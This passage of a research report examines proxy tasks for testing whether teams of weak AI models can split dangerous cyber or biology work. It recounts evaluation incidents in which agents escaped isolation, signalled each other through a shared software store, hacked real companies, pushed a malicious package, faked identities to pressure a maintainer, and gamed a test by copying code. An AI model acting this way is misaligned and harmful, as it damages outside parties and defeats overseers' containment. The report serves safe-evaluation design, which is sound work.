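A decomposition test is informative about a threat to the extent that its result transfers to the target capability. A way of dividing the proxy task that also works on the target is useful to an attacker who has weak models but doesn't know how to divide the job. So the more informative a test is about a threat, the more publishing it in full seems to help an attacker.

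Experimenters use a stand-in task to learn whether weak models can share the work of a dangerous one. That finding can carry over to the dangerous task even if the plan the models produce does not. For example, the work of writing a school timetable and a hospital rota may be equally hard to divide among several people, but a hospital could not use the school's timetable.

If weak models found a decomposition by themselves within a few attempts, an attacker with the same models could probably find it too, so publishing it mainly saves the attacker time. A human expert's plan can be riskier to publish, because it may contain knowledge the attacker could not have got from the models. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. If a report names the bottleneck step, they can see where to use a scarce expert or brief access to a strong model, although defenders can also see which step to guard.

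Matching the structure of the target task without its content, using the features compared in the previous section, can reduce the conflict. Readers must then take the match on trust, because part of the evidence for it is a description of the target, which an expert may have to keep vague. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest placing tasks in a published classification with measured similarities, and first testing whether a proxy predicts performance on other tasks close to it. Outsiders could then repeat the checks between harmless tasks, but not the final check against the dangerous one.

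Another option is to publish the scores and withhold the division into subtasks. Readers would then learn the PGR but could not tell whether the human plan had given away the answers, as the guidance in *Knowledge or Calculator?* partly did. An independent reviewer can read the plan and confirm that it names the subtasks without solving them. The experimenter can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so that a later reviewer can confirm that the plan is the same. Run logs should be withheld too, since the transcript of a successful run contains the division even if nobody wrote it down separately. The score alone can still reveal useful information if it shows that small, freely available models are enough.

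The experimenter can also restrict access to the full materials. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes host a secure register, where researchers would deposit their methods before collecting data and independent reviewers would check them. Only genuine auditors could see the methods. Groups that the institute approves could still reproduce the work, but a critic without approval would have no way to find a mistake.

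A harmless proxy that matches the target task's structure is the least burdensome option where one exists, because everything about it can be made public. Restricting access is worthwhile only if no harmless task has the same bottleneck as the target.

### Grading the proxies

The table ranks five kinds of proxy from safest to least safe. The ranking is a judgement based mainly on what someone could learn from the content and the plan, and it assumes that the run is properly isolated.

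| Proxy | Main remaining hazard | What the experimenter can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and ordinary software work | Agents that misuse their tools or internet access | Everything |
| Closed simulations | A simulation with an unnoticed way out, or a plan that works outside it | Tasks and scores, and plans after review |
| Software vulnerabilities already disclosed and fixed | Computers that lack the fix | Task list and scores, but no working attacks |
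| Ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials | Skills that carry over to harmful materials | Tasks and scores after a specialist's review |
| Dual-use tasks under restricted access | All four hazards | Summary scores |

Ordinary software work carries some risk. OpenAI reports that an agent assigned to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and submitted it as its own work.

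The safest simulations use no real machines. When Anthropic tested the model it had trained to cheat, another language model invented the result of every command, so no command actually ran. The drawback is that such simulations are less realistic. In a later, similar simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic (2026) is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

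A disclosed vulnerability is public and has a fix, but a working attack on it may still be new. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each give the agent an input that triggers a software flaw. The agent must turn that input into a working attack, so publishing the solutions would reveal considerably more than the original disclosures did and would put anyone who had not installed the fixes at risk.

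Laboratory tasks rank lower than software tasks, even with harmless materials, because a software update can make an attack obsolete, while a person who learns careful laboratory technique keeps the skill. This concern applies mainly when people do the work by hand. A written question about a failed experiment carries less of this risk and no risk of a spill.

Dual-use tasks involve knowledge or materials with both beneficial and harmful uses. They are the closest to the target capability and belong only in restricted settings.

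### The cyber-evaluation incidents of 2026

A task with harmless content can still cause harm when it is run. In 2026, five organisations reported cybersecurity tests in which AI models had acted against real systems or people. Some of the models broke out of isolation and reached the internet, some were in environments that their testers wrongly believed to be isolated, and some had been deliberately given internet access by their testers.

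The breakout happened at OpenAI in July, during tests with ExploitGym. The company was testing several models, mainly an internal research model, with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The models ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store. Agents exploited flaws in the store to exchange messages and reach the internet. Starting on 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

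In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days in all. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so their account of what the investigated agents did and why is approximate. Both OpenAI and METR describe the investigated agents as trying to pass the test. OpenAI names the search for ready-made solutions as a primary cause, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

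After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

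In four of the six runs, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error. In another run, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry's security removed it about an hour later.

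On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points midway through its run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

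Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google hacked other companies. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) in early August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. When several developers use the same testing supplier, they can all be exposed to similar mistakes.

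The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests so that conditions would resemble those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July and has found no resulting harm.

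These figures do not give a general rate of incidents. Anthropic's July count works out at one run in about 23,500 and AISI's at one in 12, under very different conditions. Even the lower rate matters for decomposition tests, however, because they need many runs. Five arms with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each task make 5,000 runs. If each run independently had Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one incident would be

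1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^5000 = 0.19

or about one in five. Independence is a simplification, since four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise.

Experimenters also can't assume that weaker models are harmless. Anthropic reports that the three models in its July disclosure used only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and that the oldest model caused the most serious damage.

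### Hidden channels between agents

A team of agents is harder to contain than a single agent because its members can communicate in ways the experimenter did not plan. OpenAI intended the agents in its ExploitGym runs to work alone, but all of them could use the same software store. After one agent left a message there, others found it, and more than 50 were taking part within a few hours.

The agents then divided the work. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for passwords and others coordinated. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

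Agents can also communicate through the public internet. In AISI's tests, one agent posted offers to collaborate on a public website, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in its four incidents.

The Hugging Face attack shows that strong models can divide up work without instructions to do so. It doesn't show whether weaker models could have done that work, because its main participants were copies of a highly capable model and nobody ran a comparison with weaker ones.

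Hidden channels also spoil the results of a decomposition test. A lone model that can read other agents' notes is no longer alone. In the earlier example, the strong model scored 60%, the weak model 10% and the weak team 45%, which gave a PGR of 0.7. If leaked notes raised the weak model's own score to 30%, the PGR would fall to

(45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5

and the task would look less decomposable than it is. A leak between the team's runs would have the opposite effect, because it would raise the team's score.

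Decomposition tests also use very hard tasks and large budgets, two conditions that OpenAI blames for the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents most involved had also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. A sound decomposition test includes tasks that a weak model can rarely solve and gives the weak model the whole team's budget. It should therefore also let a model report that it is stuck and stop, with no penalty beyond a failed attempt.

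### Conditions for a safe run

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Together with the changes at OpenAI and AISI, and the errors behind the incidents, they point to the following conditions:

- Verify the network isolation before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model under test, and the access keys should be kept elsewhere. Testers should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment.
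- Give each run its own storage and software supply, and erase both afterwards, so that no run can leave messages for another.
- Choose fictional names that match no real company, website, person or software package, and check them again shortly before the run. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as .test, that nobody can register.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if a connection turns out to be open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.
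- Confirm that the intended route can solve each task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
- Monitor actions and network traffic during the run. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that the targets were simulated.
- Name someone who can stop the run at once. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

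Early warnings help little if they don't reach the person with that authority. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that agents were communicating, and testing resumed.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, which makes good isolation more important. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its public chatbot uses. Experimenters who use a harmless proxy, such as a puzzle or an office task, can usually leave safeguards against cyberattacks on, because they are unlikely to affect the result.

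### Rules and disclosure

In an August 2026 letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for evaluations of the most advanced models, and rejected misconfiguration as an excuse. Siddik proposes a protocol that others could inspect, in which testers state the aim and limits of the test, list every tool, password and outside connection, test the connections beforehand, keep the records, and decide in advance who will pause the run and who will notify anyone affected.

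Some organisations have disclosed much more about the incidents than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published dates, numbers and causes. Irregular did not say in its account how many incidents had occurred, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether separate copies of a model colluded. Anthropic has agreed to such an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

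Incident reports, like published decompositions, can help attackers. Siddik points out that material made for defence may also enable misuse. A report can include the conditions, the number of runs, the harm and the failed safeguards without describing the steps of the attack. Investigators who need more detail can have restricted access to the transcripts.

Biological proxies come under separate rules. A US federal policy of May 2024 on dual-use research requires scientists at federally funded institutions to identify certain work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, and requires the institutions to review it. An executive order of May 2025 directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, so researchers should ask their institution's review committee which version applies before they begin. Because these rules mainly concern work with particular organisms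 and toxins, a written exercise about a harmless experiment will often fall outside them. The experimenter must then personally arrange for a specialist to review its content.

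## Capture-the-flag and software vulnerability tasks

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player exploits a flaw in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag, and submits it as proof. A program scores the attempt by comparing two strings, which makes it practical to score the thousands of runs that a decomposition test may need. Competitions also record how long human teams took, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any AI model. Most exercises also have natural steps that can serve as subtasks, such as finding the flaw, working out how to exploit it and retrieving the flag.

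### What guidance did in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve the easiest task took 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes.

For each task, the researchers wrote a series of questions that lead up to the flag. In one task, which involves a login page with a one-time password, the questions ask which file contains the login details, which contains the flaw, which piece of code is at fault, what sort of input would get past it and, finally, what the flag is. The questions amount to a supplied decomposition, because people who knew the solution wrote them.

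Each model attempted the tasks with and without the questions, and Zhang and colleagues reported three metrics. *Unguided performance* is the share of tasks solved without the questions. *Subtask-guided performance* is the share solved with them, counting only whether the model found the flag. *Subtask performance* is the average share of questions answered correctly. The first two are both end-to-end scores, but in the second the questions give the model a human plan.

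| Model | Tasks solved without questions (of 40) | Tasks solved with questions (of 40) | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

With 40 tasks, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B solved three more tasks with guidance, which doubled its score from 7.5% to 15.0%. GPT-4o solved two more (12.5% to 17.5%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer (17.5% to 15.0%). Across all eight models, the total rose from 31 to 35 solved tasks out of a possible 320. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

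The questions also changed how many steps a model could take. A model had 15 steps for the whole task without the questions, but five steps per question with them. The login task therefore allowed 25 steps in total, with only five for the last question. A model could gain from the extra steps or run out just before it reached the flag, and neither effect comes from the plan itself.

It would be easy to calculate a flattering PGR from these results. Take Llama 3.1 405B without questions as the weak model alone, the same model with questions as the weak team, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without questions as the strong model. Then

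PGR = (15.0 − 7.5) / (17.5 − 7.5) = 0.75

But this is three tasks divided by four, and if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also given the questions, no gap remains. The experiment also did not test whether separate agents could pass the work between them, because one model answered all the questions and kept its memory from one to the next.

The guidance also gave away part of the solution. On the login task, GPT-4o chose the wrong file when asked where the flaw was. The next question named the right file, and GPT-4o then answered the remaining questions and retrieved the flag. No model found this flaw without guidance. The questions contained the insight that made the task hard, which breaks the rule that a plan may name the subtasks but not their results. An experimenter can prevent this by checking that no question contains the answer to an earlier one.

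Even with that help, GPT-4o was the only one of the eight models to solve the login task. Several others identified the flaw but failed to exploit it. So a task can have a second bottleneck that stays hidden until someone supplies the answer to the first.

Subtask scores poorly predicted which models could solve whole tasks. o1-preview had the highest subtask score, 46.8%, but solved 10% of tasks in both modes. GPT-4o answered far fewer subtask questions correctly but solved more tasks. An experimenter who used subtask scores to label models "strong" and "weak" could therefore reverse the labels.

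Without guidance, none of these models solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, but the models are now far out of date. Newer models do far better on a set of short, self-contained cyber tasks run by AISI, the UK institute whose testing incident the previous section described. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model has fully solved the basic tasks in that set since at least February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six longer tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a token limit.

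The two time scales are not equivalent, since a first solve time is that of the fastest team among hundreds or thousands. Even so, Cybench probably separates the strongest current models very little. It could still be used in a decomposition test if the weak models were small enough to leave a gap between their scores and the strong model's.

### Partial credit without hints

Cybench's questions measure progress but also guide the model. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured progress without guiding the agents. They turned the published solution to each of ten exercises into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password, and did not show the list to the agents. After each run, one language model summarised the transcript and another assessed which checkpoints the agent had reached.

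The researchers tested ten models, three times on each exercise, with at most 60 steps per run. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so the results fairly represent what cheaper models can do alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints, the next best model 22% and the weakest 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent took full control of any of the ten target machines, so the researchers could not have told those agents apart by an end-to-end score alone.

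Most of the agents could use the tools and gather basic information, but they made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, they repeated commands that had already failed, started over, or redid work because they had not saved the results. Some gained access as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without first obtaining the administrator rights they needed. Dividing the work well among several agents might prevent these failures of planning and record-keeping. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest giving different stages to specialised agents but did not test this.

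Other failures look harder to fix by dividing the task. The agents did better when an exercise followed a familiar pattern and worse when the first clue was in an unusual place. A checklist helps an agent that forgets what to do next, but it does little for one that can't recognise the clue, unless the checklist also includes where to look.

Partial credit takes more work to score reliably than a flag does. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people mark 60 transcripts, with two people marking each one. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best pair of language models, one summarising the transcripts and the other judging them, agreed with the people at 0.72 on a similar scale. Every pair that used one particular model for the summaries scored below zero, probably because its summaries left out or distorted the evidence. The transcript of a team of weaker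 models is spread over several agents and may be harder to summarise, so an experimenter should check the automatic judge against human marks for the team as well as for the lone model.

The checkpoints also assume that each exercise has a single solution. As far as the researchers could tell, this was true of the ten exercises, but a team that found a different solution to a more open-ended task would lose credit.

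### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Exercises written for competitions contain planted flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects, which had already disclosed and fixed them. Each flaw is an error in how a program handles memory, and a suitable input makes the program crash.

The benchmark has two settings. In the patch-only setting, an agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and a crash log, and must repair the program. In the end-to-end setting, it receives only the program's code and the means to build it, and must find a flaw, construct an input that triggers it and write the repair. Automatic tests check that the crash is gone and that the program still works. Because each task ends in a repair rather than an attack on someone's system, the benchmark is a better proxy for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

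Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. In the table, the first three models attempted an initial set of 615 tasks and the last three attempted all 920. The last column divides the end-to-end score by the share of tasks in which the agent found and triggered a flaw.

| Model | Repairs a given flaw | Finds and triggers a flaw | End-to-end score | Success once a flaw is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
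| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 97% |

Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws it was shown but completed only 19.2% of tasks from start to finish. For GPT-5.4, the success rate after finding a flaw was

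65.9 / 67.9 = 0.97

so nearly all its failures came before the repair began. The size of the search explains much of this. The median project has 613,227 lines of code in 1,811 files, while the median official repair changes seven lines in one file. A crash log points the agent to roughly the right place.

Discovery is therefore the bottleneck, but this stage includes both noticing the flaw and constructing an input that triggers it, and the scores don't separate the two. The 97% figure also covers only the flaws that GPT-5.4 found, which tend to be easier to repair. If finding and repairing were unrelated, GPT-5.4's end-to-end score would have been about 59% (0.679 × 0.871) instead of 65.9%.

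The difference between repairing a given flaw and doing the whole job is smaller for newer models. It fell from 63 percentage points for Opus 4.5 to 46 for Opus 4.6, from 55 to 39 between the two Gemini models, and from 38 to 21 between the two GPT models. These comparisons are approximate because the task set changed, but the difference fell by 16 or 17 points for all three developers.

The budget also limited scores. Opus 4.5 costs more per token than its competitors, and over half its runs hit the $10 limit. Without that limit, its end-to-end score rose from 19.2% to 34.1%. At $1 per task, it scored 0.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.7%. The budget can therefore change which of two models counts as stronger, so a decomposition test needs to fix the budget before assigning the strong and weak roles.

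All these figures compare stages of the work within a single model. They do not compare a weak team with a strong model. They do allow a rough estimate of what a simple relay might achieve, in which one model finds flaws and another repairs them. Among the three older models, GPT-5.2-Codex was the best finder and Opus 4.5 the best repairer. If their abilities combined independently, the pair would complete

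0.302 × 0.823 = 0.25

of the tasks, against 21% and 19% for the two models alone. The pair might also spend up to twice as much. Even with a perfect repairer, the relay could not exceed 30.2%, less than half of GPT-5.4's score on the larger set. To do better, the team would need several finders that succeed on different tasks.

More copies of the same finder would probably add little. Shi and colleagues report that an agent that fails a task fails it again on a second attempt in the great majority of cases, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Such correlated errors make voting and retries ineffective. A fresh run did help when it received a summary of the failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, though part of this information came from the benchmark's own tests. With it, Opus 4.5 rose from 34.1% to 41.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%.

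All of these flaws were public, so the models could have memorized them. Shi and colleagues tested for this by comparing scores on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the older flaws and 18.8% on the newer ones, and none of the differences they tested was statistically significant.

### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker has to combine many skills. AISI's range *The Last Ones* simulates an attack on a company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the designers group the steps into nine milestones. A single agent attempts the whole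 chain with up to 100 million tokens.

No current model can fit that much text in its context window, so the agent compresses its earlier work as it goes, in effect sending messages to itself and losing some information each time. A single model's advantage of having all the information in context, which Tran and Kiela's inequality describes, is therefore smaller on a long cyber range than on a short puzzle. A team that kept good shared records might lose no more information than a single model.

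Scores on this range rose quickly. AISI found that, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, a later version from Mythos Preview's training completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result by July.

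Average step counts say little about where the runs stopped. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that a run ended at its first failure. A model that averaged 16 steps would then succeed at each step with probability 0.953, and it would complete the range in

0.953^32 = 0.21

of its attempts, or about one in five. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and completed none, which would happen about 9% of the time if the steps were equally hard. This hints that a few steps are much harder than the others, but ten runs can't settle it.

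AISI's comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is more informative about decomposition. A weak team could use these models most easily, because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Both open-weight models did relatively better on separate tasks than on a long chain. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

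GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall may mean the model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a plan over a long run. The difference matters for decomposition because a human plan could let the open model go much further if the problem is planning, but won't help if the model lacks a skill. An experimenter could find out which it is by starting the model just after the step where it stalled, with everything it should have obtained by then. If it continues smoothly, the stalled step is a bottleneck, but if it soon gets stuck again, a team would need help in several places.

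The choice of budget would matter a lot in such a test. AISI says that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus 4.5 run therefore costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs.

Later in the year, AISI built a harder range without planting any route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had paused its riskiest evaluations after its own incident and tightened its controls, and it ran these tests without internet access.

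Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons. Within those limits, the models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the earlier ranges did not require. In Meyerson and colleagues' terms, Zero Energy tests insight as well as execution.

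Nobody appears to have published an equal-budget comparison of a weak team with a single strong model on any of these benchmarks. Shi and colleagues and Al-Kaswan and colleagues both mention teams of agents only as a future direction. Zero Energy would suit the experiment unusually well because GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds and GPT-5.6 Sol always fails. The gap is as wide as possible, and the PGR of a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents would be the share of runs the team completed. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. If every run cost that much, ten runs in each of the five arms would cost about $8,400.

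The human-plan arm would need care on this range. AISI planted no route, so the only known solutions are those that the strong models found. If a person wrote the plan from those models' transcripts, the weak team would receive a strong model's insight, and the arm would measure the same thing as the strong-plan arm.

### How exercises differ from real intrusions

Competition exercises, benchmark tasks and ranges all simplify the work of a real attacker. Most of these simplifications make a weak team look more capable than it would be in practice, but the last one in the table makes it look less capable.

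| Feature | In most exercises | In a real intrusion | Likely effect on a weak team's measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability | A solution exists, and the player knows it | There may be no way in | Overstates |
| Goal | One flag or file, with an automatic check | The attacker decides what is worth taking | Overstates |
| Starting point | Often already inside the network | The attacker must first get in | Overstates if entry is the bottleneck |
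| Defenders | None, or automated protection only | People investigate and respond | Overstates |
| Stealth and persistence | Rarely needed | Often needed for weeks | Overstates |
| Choice of target | One fixed target | Often any of many | Understates |

Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every Cybench task to make sure that it could be solved. An agent that knows there is a flaw can keep looking until it finds one. If a team doesn't know whether there is a flaw, and one member reports that the system is sound, the coordinator can't tell whether that member missed something. Weak members miss more, and some also claim success they haven't had. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim to have repaired a program without having checked. An experimenter could measure the effect of this uncertainty by mixing in a few systems without a flaw and recording how much time each arm spends on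 them and how often it wrongly claims success.

A clear goal has a similar effect. With a flag, an agent can check at once whether it has finished, and a team can settle any disagreement between its members. A real attacker who has entered a network must work out which of thousands of files matter. In a team, that judgement depends on what the other members have seen, so it is difficult to hand over as a separate subtask. Even Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, had a single narrow objective.

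AISI's original ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test the search for a way in. If the CyberGym-E2E results carry over, that search could be the step where weaker models fall furthest behind, and a team of them might do well on the range because the hardest step was already done.

The lack of defenders matters most for agents that make many mistakes. The cheaper models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested often repeated failed commands without penalty. On a monitored network, each repetition would give defenders another chance to notice the attack. As the earlier arithmetic on failed attempts showed, even a modest chance that a failure ends the effort hurts a weak model far more than a strong one. A team may be at a further disadvantage because several agents working at once create more activity than one. Zero Energy included automated protection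 but nobody to respond to alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Leaving stealth out of a proxy task is less straightforward. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores several skills separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. They scored 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. Requiring stealth would therefore lower both models' end-to-end scores without widening the gap between them much. A proxy task that omits stealth may exaggerate how dangerous both the strong model and the weak team are, but still show roughly which parts of the work need a strong model. This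 conclusion rests on one pair of models, and neither is weak by ordinary standards.

Persistence, or keeping access to a network over a long period, depends more on shared records. Every agent must know which accounts and machines the others are using and what they have changed, or it may undo or expose their work. The cheaper agents rarely saved their results even within a single run. An exercise that lasts a few hours leaves most of this difficulty untested.

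Counting only one chosen flaw can instead miss real successes. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but the repair also fixed the flaw the benchmark's designers had in mind in only 22.2% of tasks. A score tied to that flaw would have missed about two-thirds of the successes. Real attackers often have even more choice of target. Criminals who want money may not care which company they break into, and attempts on different companies can run in parallel without communicating. A weak model that succeeds against one company in 50 would average two successes in 100 attempts without any teamwork.

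This applies less to an attacker who wants one particular organisation. An experimenter should therefore decide which of these two threats to test before choosing tasks. For a criminal who doesn't care which target they hit, the test should include many targets of varying difficulty and count how many each arm breaks into for the same money. For an attacker with a single target, it should include one well-defended system, limit failed attempts and have someone respond to alerts.

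## Laboratory protocol troubleshooting and harmless biology work

Capture-the-flag exercises take place entirely on computers, so a program can run and score them. Biology also requires someone to handle liquids, cells and equipment, and untrained people often fail at this work even when they have read what to do. One reason is that they lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into writing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI can help non-experts find biological information, but that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill are still significant barriers for them.

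A *protocol* is the written procedure for an experiment. In a protocol troubleshooting task, a person or model must work out why an ordinary experiment failed. These tasks use harmless material but test some tacit knowledge, because scientists usually learn troubleshooting by seeing many experiments fail. Researchers therefore treat a good score as a sign that a model could supply some of the experience a novice lacks.

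Suppose a student wants to know how the amount of sugar affects the gas that baker's yeast produces. Following the protocol, the student dissolves the sugar in freshly boiled water, stirs in the yeast, stretches a balloon over each bottle and measures the balloons after an hour. None of them inflates, because very hot water kills yeast and the protocol omits the step of letting the water cool. A harder question might use a correct protocol and include the detail that the balloons nearest an open window stayed small. Someone who has worked with yeast would suspect the cold air before the sugar.

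### Written tests

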